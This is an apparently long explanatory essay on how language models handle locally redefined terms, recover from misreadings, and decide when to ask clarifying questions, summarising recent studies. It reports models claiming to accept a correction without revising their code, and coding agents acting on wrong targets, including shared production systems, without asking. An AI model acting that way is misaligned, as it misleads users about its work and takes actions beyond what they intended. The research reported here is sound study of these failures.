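These rates are unreliable. Claude's rates add up to only a third of its errors. The paper's list of failures shows all three models assuming how a reset signal works when the prompt hadn't specified it, yet the table records no assumption injection for Claude or ChatGPT. The list also has eight failures for Gemini, although a score of 80% implies six. The study is good evidence that such models can revert even on short, elementary tasks, but it has too few test problems to tell us much about how often they do.

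### Stronger models and real contracts

Researchers once expected larger models to be worse at keeping to a local meaning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task that redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. In more than half of the model families tested, the largest model did no better than chance. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues also found in *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025) that performance fell with size when they changed the values of physical constants and units.

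In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), Wu and Xiao reran 1,244 of the 2023 items. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. Without the definitions, the two OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were responding to the definitions.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* gave familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings, and the larger model in each of four families also used the new meaning more often. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 used it in about 98% of translations, but in 29% when the prompt told it to ignore the definition. With reasoning on, that 29% fell to 0%. Seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time even when told to ignore it. A team should therefore delete outdated glossary entries, because telling the assistant to disregard them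 may not work.

Real documents are harder than these short tests. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 multiple-choice questions about commercial contracts. In one, the contract limited "Trademarks" to the names listed in an exhibit, and the model had to decide whether a distributor must report misuse of a similar, unlisted name. Adding the contracts' definitions raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. This corrected 163 wrong answers but made 83 right answers wrong, and 157 of the original errors remained.

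A model sorted the remaining errors by likely cause. It attributed 53 to use of the usual meaning, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing connections with other parts of the contract, and 15 to inadequate definitions. Nobody has confirmed these causes, but if they are right, only about 3.5% of the 1,500 answers were still wrong because the model kept to the usual meaning. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, built around the definitions themselves, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. A definition therefore seems to work well when it contains everything the question depends on, and less well when the answer also depends on an exhibit or another clause.

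### What later text can do to a definition

An engineer who defines a word in a prompt usually adds messages, log files and documents after the definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested whether a single later sentence could change the definition's effect.

One study tested a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 870 ordered pairs formed from 30 common words. For example, the model reads an instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the original word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

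They then put one sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, without explaining why it was there.

| Sentence after the instruction that "letter" means "mouse" | How it relates to the instruction | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | Uses "letter" in its new sense | Almost none |
| Someone posts a mouse | Implies the opposite redefinition | The original word becomes more likely again |
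| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Calls a mouse by its usual name | The original word becomes more likely again |
| Someone posts a letter | Uses "letter" in its usual sense | The redefined word becomes less likely, but the original word does not gain to match |

Without the instruction, the sentences had very little effect. The definition had a strong effect, but one ordinary sentence could reverse it.

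Something similar could happen to the engineer. A page about the database, retrieved after the definition, would use "Atlas" in its usual sense, like the sentence about posting a letter. A design document that calls the billing service "the invoicing platform" would be like the sentence in which a mouse keeps its usual name.

There is a serious problem with applying the result this way, however, because the instruction was about how to interpret "letter", but the test measured which word the model would write. A model that calls a mouse "mouse" may still understand "letter" in its new sense. In one variation, the instruction told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them, and the completions still followed broadly the same pattern, so they are a poor measure of what the model understood. An assistant does little harm if it writes "the billing service"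 where the team would write "Atlas", but it does harm if it reads "Atlas" as the database, and this experiment didn't directly test for that kind of misreading.

### Reconciling the three studies

Wang found interference almost everywhere, Thota and colleagues found only a few wrong answers, and Goworek and Dubossarsky found that one sentence could reverse a definition's effect. These results can all be true, because a definition can favour the new meaning strongly without removing the old one. Rearranging the formula for interference gives

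conflict score = neutral score − interference

The preferred answer changes only if the interference is larger than the neutral score. In the "doctor" example, the neutral score was nearly twice the interference, so the answer stayed the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the definition of Atlas favours the billing service by 5 units and the usual meaning takes away 3, leaving a score of 2. If these are the only two readings, the model gives the billing service a probability of about 88%. The engineer then pastes in a long log that mentions clusters and indexes, which shifts the score 3 units towards the database, to −1. The probability of the billing service falls to about 27%, even though the definition is still in the prompt and the model may have used it correctly an hour earlier.

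This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested all of it in one model. Wang measured probabilities in models with up to 9 billion parameters, Goworek and Dubossarsky used a single 14-billion-parameter model, and Thota and colleagues recorded only the answers.

### Which words are most at risk

The main risk is that a model will revert to a word's usual meaning when that meaning is strong and fits the context. In the translation study, models used the new meaning in 86% of responses when the sentence supported it and 64% when the sentence supported the usual one. They used the new meaning in 80% of responses when both meanings fitted the sentence and came from the same category, such as two animals.

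By this standard, Atlas is a risky name, because an engineer's messages about a slow system contain many words that fit the database. A team still choosing a name could avoid the problem by picking one like Zembrik, which has no usual meaning for a model to revert to. The warehouse's "orphan" has a strong usual meaning, but requests about pallets and loading bays keep supporting the local one.

Wang's method is harder to apply to "active customer" because it needs a distractor that clearly belongs to only one meaning, and the two definitions of an active customer share nearly all their associations. The contract questions are a better guide because they also depend on where a term's boundary lies. Related words may cause further difficulty. An assistant could correctly count active customers by their contracts, then treat a customer as "inactive" after twelve months without a purchase, because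 the glossary defines only "active".

### What this means for a glossary entry

A glossary entry should state the meaning without hedging. When the translation study changed "means" to "may mean", use of the new meaning fell from 75% to 57%, and models depended more on whether the sentence supported it. A plain dictionary entry did better (82%) than the same definition presented as part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin (78%) or a game (72%). Telling the model to use the entry even where it conflicted with standard Mandarin raised the figure slightly, to 84%.

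Repeating the entry in one place does not help; five copies in a row did slightly worse than one. But models used the new meaning 87% of the time when one copy came before the task and another after the text to translate, compared with 75% when two copies were together in the middle. Software that supplies definitions could therefore repeat the relevant one after a long log or document, just before the model answers.

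The source's wording is also safer than a paraphrase. On the 671 contract questions, accuracy was 98.2% with the original text and 90.3% with a model's rewritten definitions. Asking the assistant to define the term from its own knowledge barely helps. When Wu and Xiao tried this on questions about an invented company vocabulary, 86 wrong answers became right and 79 right answers became wrong. With definitions from the source, 209 wrong answers became right and 6 right answers became wrong.

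The scope of an entry matters even within one team. The billing team may well keep its records in the real Atlas database, and an entry that says only "Atlas means the billing service" could then lead a model to mistake the database for the service. Wu and Xiao found that models sometimes applied glossary meanings to questions that needed the usual one, and that stating the scope reduced some of these errors. A reasonable entry would be: "In the billing team's messages, Atlas is the service that produces customers' monthly invoices. The database vendor's product is always 'Atlas DB'." This works only if the team always writes "Atlas DB" when it means the database.

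It is less clear whether to add "not the cloud database" when the team has no such database. The warning rules out the most likely mistake, but it also mentions the database in every prompt that includes the entry. None of these experiments tested such a warning on a name like Atlas.

### What nobody has tested on the strongest models

GPT-6 Astra's 99.8% comes from short prompts in which the question closely follows the definition. None of these studies gave a model a definition and then followed it through a day's work. Even a very low rate of reversion could matter there. If a model reverted in 0.2% of its uses of a word, and each use were independent, the chance of at least one reversion in 200 uses would be

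1 − 0.998^200 ≈ 33%

In practice, a model's uses of a word are not independent. A model that has used "Atlas" correctly fifty times has fifty good examples in its context, which should help. If it reverts once to the usual meaning, its context also contains a bad example, and later steps may build on it.

The studies also didn't test Anthropic's or Google's strongest models of late 2026. The experiments on interference and on inserted sentences used only small and medium-sized open models, so it is unknown whether a long log full of database terms could make one of the strongest models revert to a word's usual meaning. The contract questions, the closest test of terms like "active customer", used GPT-5.6 Terra, which had followed definitions less reliably than GPT-6 Astra on the short items.

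## Whether a wrong reading can be corrected later

Acting on a best guess is reasonable if mistakes are easy to correct. An engineer who gets advice about the wrong Atlas can say "no, I meant our Atlas". If the next answer is as good as it would have been without the mistake, the guess has wasted only one exchange. People constantly rely on such corrections when they talk to each other, but models often keep parts of the wrong reading after being corrected.

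### How people correct a misunderstanding

People mostly carry on until something shows that they have misunderstood each other. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, compare this to asking forgiveness instead of permission. In one of their recordings, a mother who has finished cooking asks her daughter to "switch that off". The daughter's reply shows that she is thinking of the oven alarm, so the mother explains that she meant the television.

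In third position repair, the request comes first, the reply second and the correction third. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives the example of a press officer in a civil defence headquarters who asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She says she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and begins listing closed roads. The correction gives him a second chance to answer the original question, and he drops the shelters without trying to turn one list into the other.

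A correction like this works only if the speaker can tell from the reply how they were misunderstood. In another of Schegloff's examples, a caller with a suspended driving licence tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host takes him for an instructor and asks what he does there. The caller doesn't see what the question assumes, so he says "Excuse me?", and explains only several turns later that he isn't an instructor yet.

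An assistant's user needs the same two pieces of information. Advice about clusters gives both to an engineer who knows the database, but an engineer who has never used it may notice only that the advice is odd. A figure alone gives the manager neither piece of information.

Even a user who sees the mistake may not mention it. Schegloff notes that speakers who let a misunderstanding pass can seem to have accepted it. If the engineer ignores a paragraph about connection limits and asks the next question, the assistant has one more reason to think that Atlas is the database.

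The listener can also catch the mistake. In one of Schegloff's examples, a civil defence director phones a truck yard manager called Phil, but the manager's son, also called Phil, answers and thinks the call is for him. When the director asks about requests for trucks, the son says, "Oh you want my daddy." An assistant could correct itself in the same way when the engineer mentions late invoices. Schegloff found only a handful of these cases, because people usually deal with a misunderstanding sooner.

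If neither speaker notices a wrong reading, there is no later point in the conversation where it would regularly be corrected. During the Vietnam War, a caller to a radio show said that American troops were "there" under the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam and told him to check his facts, and they were soon almost shouting. Each thought the other was simply wrong, and they discovered the mistake only because the caller rang back with an almanac.

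These are all conversations between people, whose turns are usually short. The chief engineer lost only a few words when he gave up his list of shelters, but an assistant may write a whole program before the user sees how it understood the request. The program also stays in the conversation, so the model reads it again before writing the corrected version.

### When a correction becomes a patch

In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues at Meta tested whether models abandon a reading after the user corrects it. In their opening example, a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board. The researchers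 call such traces of the old reading "contamination".

By Bayesian reasoning, a correction should reduce the probability of the old reading almost to zero, because hardly anyone who meant the database would say "Atlas is our billing service". Lin and colleagues think models often behave as if they had settled on one reading and then added the correction to it. The researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they look for traces of the old reading in the final answer.

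The study used 290 generated writing, planning and coding tasks, each with an ambiguous request and a later clarification, and another 50 written by hand. It tested Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7,160 trials. Gemini-2.5-Pro also judged the answers, including its own, so it may have overlooked the kinds of faults it tends to produce. Both models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

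The same information led to different results depending on its order. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded 54.2% of the time with the full version of the task, 50.0% when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. The figures for Gemini-2.5-Flash were 62.3%, 55.4% and 45.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro followed about 74% of the explicit constraints in all three versions, so its lower success rates probably didn't come from missing more of the stated requirements. But it failed nearly half the time even with the full version, so order doesn't explain many of its failures.

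Lin and colleagues caution that the effect may overlap with recency bias, a tendency to give the latest text more weight. In its simplest form, that bias should have raised success when the clarification came last, but success was lower. Other effects of position are possible, and contamination did not follow the same pattern in both models.

The type of task made a large difference. In this table, the last two columns come from a separate experiment:

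| Task | Success, ambiguous request first | Contamination | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Contamination is an average severity score rather than a share of answers, so it can exceed 1. It was twice as high in coding as in writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure but is easier to edit out of a memo. The coding tasks may also have been harder in general, which would account for some of the difference in success.

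In at least 7% of the coding trials, the model acknowledged the correction but did not revise its work. So a reply that begins "You're right, Atlas is your billing service" is weak evidence that the code below it is about the billing service.

### Summaries and step-by-step reasoning

An assistant might avoid contamination by keeping better track of the conversation. Lin and colleagues compared the plain conversation history with several ways of doing this:

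| Method | Success | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary of the conversation | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Record of a single current reading | 44.6% | 0.295 |

Summaries improved success but also increased contamination. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries turned an open question into a settled one. A summary might say that the engineer "asked about the slow Atlas database", although the engineer never mentioned a database. This matters for long jobs, where software often replaces older messages with a summary. The record of a single reading probably did worse for the same reason, since it had no place to mark a reading as a guess.

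Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The model committed to the wrong reading in its reasoning only 7.5% of the time, so watching for such statements would miss most failures. Asking the model to list several possible readings led to by far the worst contamination (1.029). A list apparently doesn't help unless the model also removes the readings the user has ruled out.

### Telling the model to start again

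Lin and colleagues also tried an explicit rollback, telling the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The percentages fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers treat the experiment as a check on their explanation, not as a general solution.

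In another small experiment, they compared four ways of handling the ambiguous request. A model that answered directly committed to the wrong reading 40.0% of the time, with a contamination score of 1.20. Listing its assumptions reduced these figures to 27.3% and 0.82. Asking first eliminated wrong commitments but left a contamination score of 0.40. A two-phase policy, in which the model settled the open questions and then wrote the answer from the clarified request, reduced both figures to zero. Judging by the percentages, each policy was probably tested in only ten or eleven trials.

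The two-phase result is evidence that wrong readings can be prevented, but not that they can be corrected later, because the model answered only after the user's meaning was clear. The policy also helps only if the model detects that something is unclear, which is unlikely with Atlas.

### What earlier answers do to later ones

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides much larger-scale evidence that a bad start is hard to recover from. A simulated user revealed each of 600 complete instructions in pieces, one message at a time. In a maths problem about snowballs, for example, the user first asked only how long Jay would need to get ready. Later messages gave his rate of work, his target and how fast the snowballs melted.

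In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, fifteen models did 39% worse on average when details were missing at first than when they had the complete instructions from the start. They often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied too much on that answer. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the rest.

With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tested whether repeating the information would help:

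| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then a recap of everything | 76.6% | 66.5% |

The list and the final recap both gave the model all the pieces in a single message, but GPT-4o did 14 points worse with the recap. The main difference was the conversation before the recap, which included the model's own earlier answers. Restating a request correctly therefore helps, but less than stating it correctly in a new conversation.

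Results also became much less predictable. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and measured

unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

The gap between the models' 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled when the information arrived in pieces, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. The models could often still do the task, so a second attempt was worth making. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and paste the result into a new conversation. The user should check the summary first, because a model that still misreads "Atlas" as the database may write "database" there and carry the mistake over.

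In these conversations, the user added missing details and did not correct a misread word, so the study is only indirect evidence about local senses. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. When translating a document a few sentences at a time, neither of the two models tested got noticeably worse, so a mistake seems to do most damage when a new fact changes the whole answer.

### Revising too readily

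A model can also give up a good reading too easily. Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Surprise*, studied when a listener should revise, using conversations in which one person has a photograph that the other hasn't yet seen. Their small models followed each conversation and tried to pick the photograph from a large collection. After every message, the model updated its estimate of which parts of the image the conversation was about:

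new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × evidence from this message

The researchers compared four ways of setting r, the rate of revision. Two kept r at 0.1 and differed only in training. The third raised r when a message fitted the old estimate badly. The fourth learned to set r from several signals, including how uncertain the model already was.

Revising at every mismatch worked much worse than never revising. The right photograph was among that model's top ten choices only 8.6% of the time, compared with 26% for a model that never updated and about 42% for each of the others. The learned policy tended to keep its reading after a single mismatch and revise it as uncertainty built up. But it chose photographs no better than the model with a constant rate, so the study by Liu and colleagues is better evidence against overreacting than for any particular alternative.

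They didn't test chat assistants. One mention of invoices is a clue, and it might reasonably shift an assistant's reading only a little. But if the engineer says "Atlas is our billing service", that explicit correction should replace the old reading at once, whereas a revision rate of 0.1 would leave 90% of it in place.

### Correcting the reading instead of the output

A user who can see only the output has to work out what the assistant misunderstood. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) proposes showing the user the assistant's interpretation and letting them change it. Its example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The assistant might show that it is aiming for bright colours and cartoons, and the user could replace these with bold shapes and less text. The user could also add missing context, such as that children will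 see the poster from across a hallway, or change which qualities matter most.

For the manager, this would turn a stated assumption about active customers into a setting to edit beside the figure.

Subramonyam and colleagues also warn of collateral change, in which a repair spoils parts of the work that were already right. Their framework describes possible repairs, but they haven't tested whether it helps people. They applied it to problems users had reported with three existing tools, one each for quiz questions, creative coding and argumentative essays, and worked out how each problem might be repaired. They also say the displayed interpretation need not match what is happening inside the model. An assistant could display "Atlas: billing service" and still write code for a database.

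### Atlas in code

Suppose the engineer asks for a program that warns the team when Atlas is getting slow. The assistant takes Atlas to be the database. It writes a function that checks a cluster every minute and moves it to a larger tier when it nears its connection limit. The engineer replies, "No, Atlas is our billing service. It's the monthly invoicing run that gets slow." The assistant apologises and produces this:

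```
def check_billing_service(cluster_id, minute):
    m = read_metrics(cluster_id, minute)
    if m.connections > 0.8 * m.connection_limit or m.invoice_seconds > 60:
        move_to_larger_tier(cluster_id)
```

Parts of the wrong reading remain in the function, even though it has a new name and a new condition about invoices. It still takes the identifier of a database cluster, so any other program that calls it has to supply one. It still checks one minute at a time, although what matters is whether the whole run will finish on schedule. It still responds by moving to a larger database, which is unlikely to speed up a run that is slow because it handles customers one at a time.

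Someone starting from the corrected request might write this instead:

```
def check_invoice_run(run_id, deadline):
    run = read_run(run_id)
    finish = now() + run.customers_left * run.average_time_per_customer
    if finish > deadline:
        warn_team(run_id, slowest_customers(run_id))
```

The function now takes an invoicing run and a deadline, estimates when the run will finish, and warns the team as the engineer asked. It also needs a start and finish time for each customer to find the slowest ones, but the first version stored only one row of measurements per minute. If the first version had already run through the end of a month, rewriting the function could not recover those times, and the team would have to wait for the next invoicing run.

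Some of the original program may be worth keeping. Code that posts a message in the team's chat works the same way whatever Atlas is, and rewriting it could introduce new errors. To decide what to keep, the engineer can ask whether a programmer who had seen only the corrected request would have any reason to include each name, parameter and stored field. Searching the program for "cluster" would find the wrong parameter but miss the choice to measure by the minute.

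The manager's mistake is much easier to undo, because the assistant only has to replace one short query with another. But if the board has already acted on the report, a new query won't undo the decision.

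## When a question is worth its cost

Asking what a word means before starting work avoids the traces that a corrected misreading can leave in a program or a memo. But the question takes the user's time, and often the assistant's reading would have been right anyway. The assistant therefore has to weigh that time against the harm a misreading might cause.

### The decision rule

Say that the assistant's best reading is right with probability p, that acting on a wrong reading costs L, and that a question which settles the matter costs c. If the assistant acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − p)L, so it should ask when

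(1 − p)L > c

In the earlier example, the assistant used the clue about late invoices to estimate a 0.69 probability that Atlas was something other than the cloud database. Suppose that acting on that reading would waste 60 minutes of the engineer's time if it were wrong, and that asking a question would take 1 minute. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.31 × 60 = 18.6 minutes, so the assistant should ask. It should go ahead only if it is more than 98.3% sure (1 − 1/60). If a mistake would waste only 5 minutes, being 80% sure would be enough.

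Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the general form of this rule, which comes from decision theory, to language models:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks the most valuable question it can find, as long as the value exceeds the cost. If the answer always reveals the right reading and every wrong reading carries a loss of L, the value is (1 − p)L, as above. A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but the right threshold depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on tasks that included guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10. Their value-based rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned threshold in 18 of 20 settings.

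In those two guessing tasks, the right answer was always on a list that the agent had. The rule can fail here because the engineer's billing service isn't on any list the assistant has. Suppose the assistant overlooks the invoices and is 99% confident that Atlas is the database. It calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than the time a question would take, so it doesn't ask. If the earlier estimate was sound, there is only a 31% chance that Atlas means the database, and the real expected loss is 0.69 × 60 = 41.4 minutes.

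The assistant's calculation is correct, but its estimate of p is too high. Higher stakes can make up for some overconfidence, since at 99% it would still ask if a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. But if it never considers another meaning, p is 1 and it won't ask, however high the stakes.

L is also hard to know in practice. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by using planning tasks that a solver can work out exactly. For each fact missing from the request and the records, the solver computes the regret, which is how much worse the decision is without that fact. A simulated operator holds these facts but answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking whether there is anything else it should know. An assistant helping the manager has no solver, so it has to use clues, such as a mention of the board, to guess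 how much harm a wrong customer count would do.

### Choosing among questions

When a request is unclear in several ways, one way to decide what to ask about first is expected information gain, the amount by which the answer to a question should reduce uncertainty, on average. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used it for database questions in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*. Their system has a language model write several candidate queries with probabilities, finds where the queries differ, and asks the user about the difference with the highest expected gain. It then discards the queries that the answer rules out and repeats the process.

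In their example, a user asks for a list of employees "who joined after 2020 in sales", and the model writes four queries:

| Query | Probability | Joining date | Details shown | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | After 1 January 2020 | All | Sales |
| B | 0.2 | After 1 January 2020 | ID and name | Sales |
| C | 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | All | Sales |
| D | 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | ID and name | Sales or marketing |

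The entropy of these probabilities, using base-2 logarithms, is 1.922 bits. Suppose the system asks about the department. There is an 80% chance that the user means sales alone, which leaves A, B and C with an entropy of 1.5 bits, and a 20% chance that only D is left, with an entropy of 0. The expected gain is

1.922 − (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.722 bits

By the same arithmetic, asking about the date gains 0.971 bits, so it is the better question.

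Qiu and colleagues tried this on 290 questions for which the model's most probable query had a probability below 0.7. The chosen query returned the right result 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% when a simpler measure of information that ignored the probabilities was used to choose the clarifying question, and about 70% when the clarifying question was chosen at random. The choice of clarifying question helped, but not by much. Simulated users answered the clarifying questions, which real users would sometimes misunderstand.

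Information gain ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. In the same example, asking which details to display gains 0.971 bits, exactly as much as asking about the date, but a wrong date gives the user the wrong people, while a few extra columns do hardly any harm. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares methods based on uncertainty alone with a system that also considers the results. The system generates several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers and estimates how much better the final result would be. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty alone gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

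Both kinds of calculation depend on the candidates. If every query the assistant writes for the manager counts purchases, it may ask whether to go back 90 days or a year, but it won't ask about contracts. A real manager might happen to reply "neither", which would settle the matter. "What counts as an active customer here?" is a better question because the answer can contain a meaning that isn't among the candidates. Its value is also harder to estimate in advance. Dong and colleagues limited their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because it had to simulate every possible answer.

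### What a question does to the user

Asking a question takes time. Zheng and colleagues found another possible drawback, which is that people who have answered questions check the result less carefully.

Each of 180 participants was given three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements that the recommendation had to meet. Half the participants saw the assistant's recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Each recommendation was three paragraphs long, and two of each participant's three recommendations broke one of the listed requirements. For example, a recommended lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but arrive in two weeks, when the deadline was one week.

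| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

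The last difference could be due to chance, but the others are statistically reliable. Participants' general trust in the assistant did not differ reliably between the groups. People who had answered questions accepted more of everything, whether it was right or wrong. They were about as good as the others at telling the two apart, since the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong material was 24 points, compared with 22 for the rest.

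The effect was stronger for parts of the task the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those parts, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. The paragraphs covering those parts also matched what the participant had just chosen, which may have made them more convincing, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

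The study also can't show whether questions make answers more accurate, because the researchers assembled every recommendation from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Its questions were about preferences, so applying the findings to word meanings is an inference. If the inference holds, a manager who is asked "past 90 days or past year?" and picks the year without much thought will feel that the definition has been agreed, and may check the figure of 1,310 even less closely. A question about the wrong difference could then do more harm than not asking.

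The rule can include this loss of checking. Acceptance of faulty recommendations rose by 13 percentage points. If a 10% chance of error remains after the question and an accepted error wastes 60 minutes, the lost checking wastes 0.13 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.78 minutes on average, nearly as much as the minute the question takes. Repeating the full definition beside the result might restore some of that checking, but the experiment didn't test this.

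### What agents do instead of asking

Agents that followed the decision rule would ask more often when a reference was unclear, and more often still when a mistake would be serious. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether they do with UnderspecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ only in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. A program compares the system before and after each run to see what the agent changed.

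The agents were Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, programs that let a model run commands on a computer. They ran with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4 in five combinations, and nobody had to approve their commands. These are the results for the runs in which the agent acted:

| How the instruction identified the target | Right action and nothing more | Acted on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
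| Full, unique name | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Vaguest reference, such as "the old one" | 8.6% | 75.1% |

Even with the vaguest references, the five combinations acted in 36% to 81% of runs, though they asked more often as the target became less certain. Vague wording about the action did much less damage, since an agent can often work out the action once it knows the target.

The stakes made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to a shared or production system. In the rule's terms, they responded a little to p and hardly at all to L. The software around the model made a difference too. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs under Codex and 10.5% under OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask.

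Of the studies of agents here, this one comes closest to the problem of what a name refers to, but only in its part about targets. "The old one" is obviously vague, so an agent can look at the candidates and ask which one the user means. "Restart Atlas" seems to give a full, unique name, and the agents were least likely to question instructions of that kind. If the team has both a billing service and a database called Atlas, the instruction is just as ambiguous, but its wording gives the agent no reason to ask.

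In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined missing detail more broadly. They took 48 office and computing tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (the entities, data sources and tools the task depends on) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules.

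Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect that answers would have had. When an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the same task under complete instructions. The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when their instructions were complete.

| What was unclear | Ambiguous: success | With questions answered (estimate) | Missing: success | With questions answered (estimate) |
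|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimated gains are small mostly because the agents rarely asked questions. Three of the four agent programs asked in about 10% of the incomplete tasks, and the fourth in 27%. Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing altogether, which is also the easiest gap to notice. The zero for missing constraints is not as bad as it looks, because nobody had told the agents about the rules they were breaking. In one such task, the request encouraged them to use material that the hidden rules prohibited.

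Only the "ambiguous context" row has much to do with reference. In one of its tasks, the complete request specifies which source of sales data is authoritative, while the ambiguous one mentions only "available task sources". Agents used the most tokens in this condition, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 under complete instructions. They had apparently searched and compared sources when they might have learned which one to use by asking.

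Reports that take a long time to produce raise the cost of a wrong guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long answers. They removed the scope of a question, such as its period or place, removed the user's preferences, or replaced technical terms with general words. They then sorted the replies by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of having noticed anything. These are the ranges across three sets of questions when all three kinds of information were gone:

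| Agent | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

On one set, DR Tulu's average score for covering what the user wanted to know fell from 0.79 to 0.29. On the other two sets, the citations from DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 supported their claims about as well as before. The reports mainly went wrong by answering different questions, and checking the references would not have revealed this.

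Stating an assumption did not protect the quality of answers. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. This doesn't show that stating the assumption caused the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly large gaps, and that the unnoticed gaps may have been easier to fill correctly. There was also nobody to object to the assumptions.

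Most of this study concerns missing detail. Its changes in terminology do involve words, but they create the opposite problem from Atlas. Replacing the name of a fungus species with "a fungus" gives the agent a word that is too general, which lowered one answer's score from 0.75 to 0.25. The engineer uses a word that seems perfectly specific but means something else.

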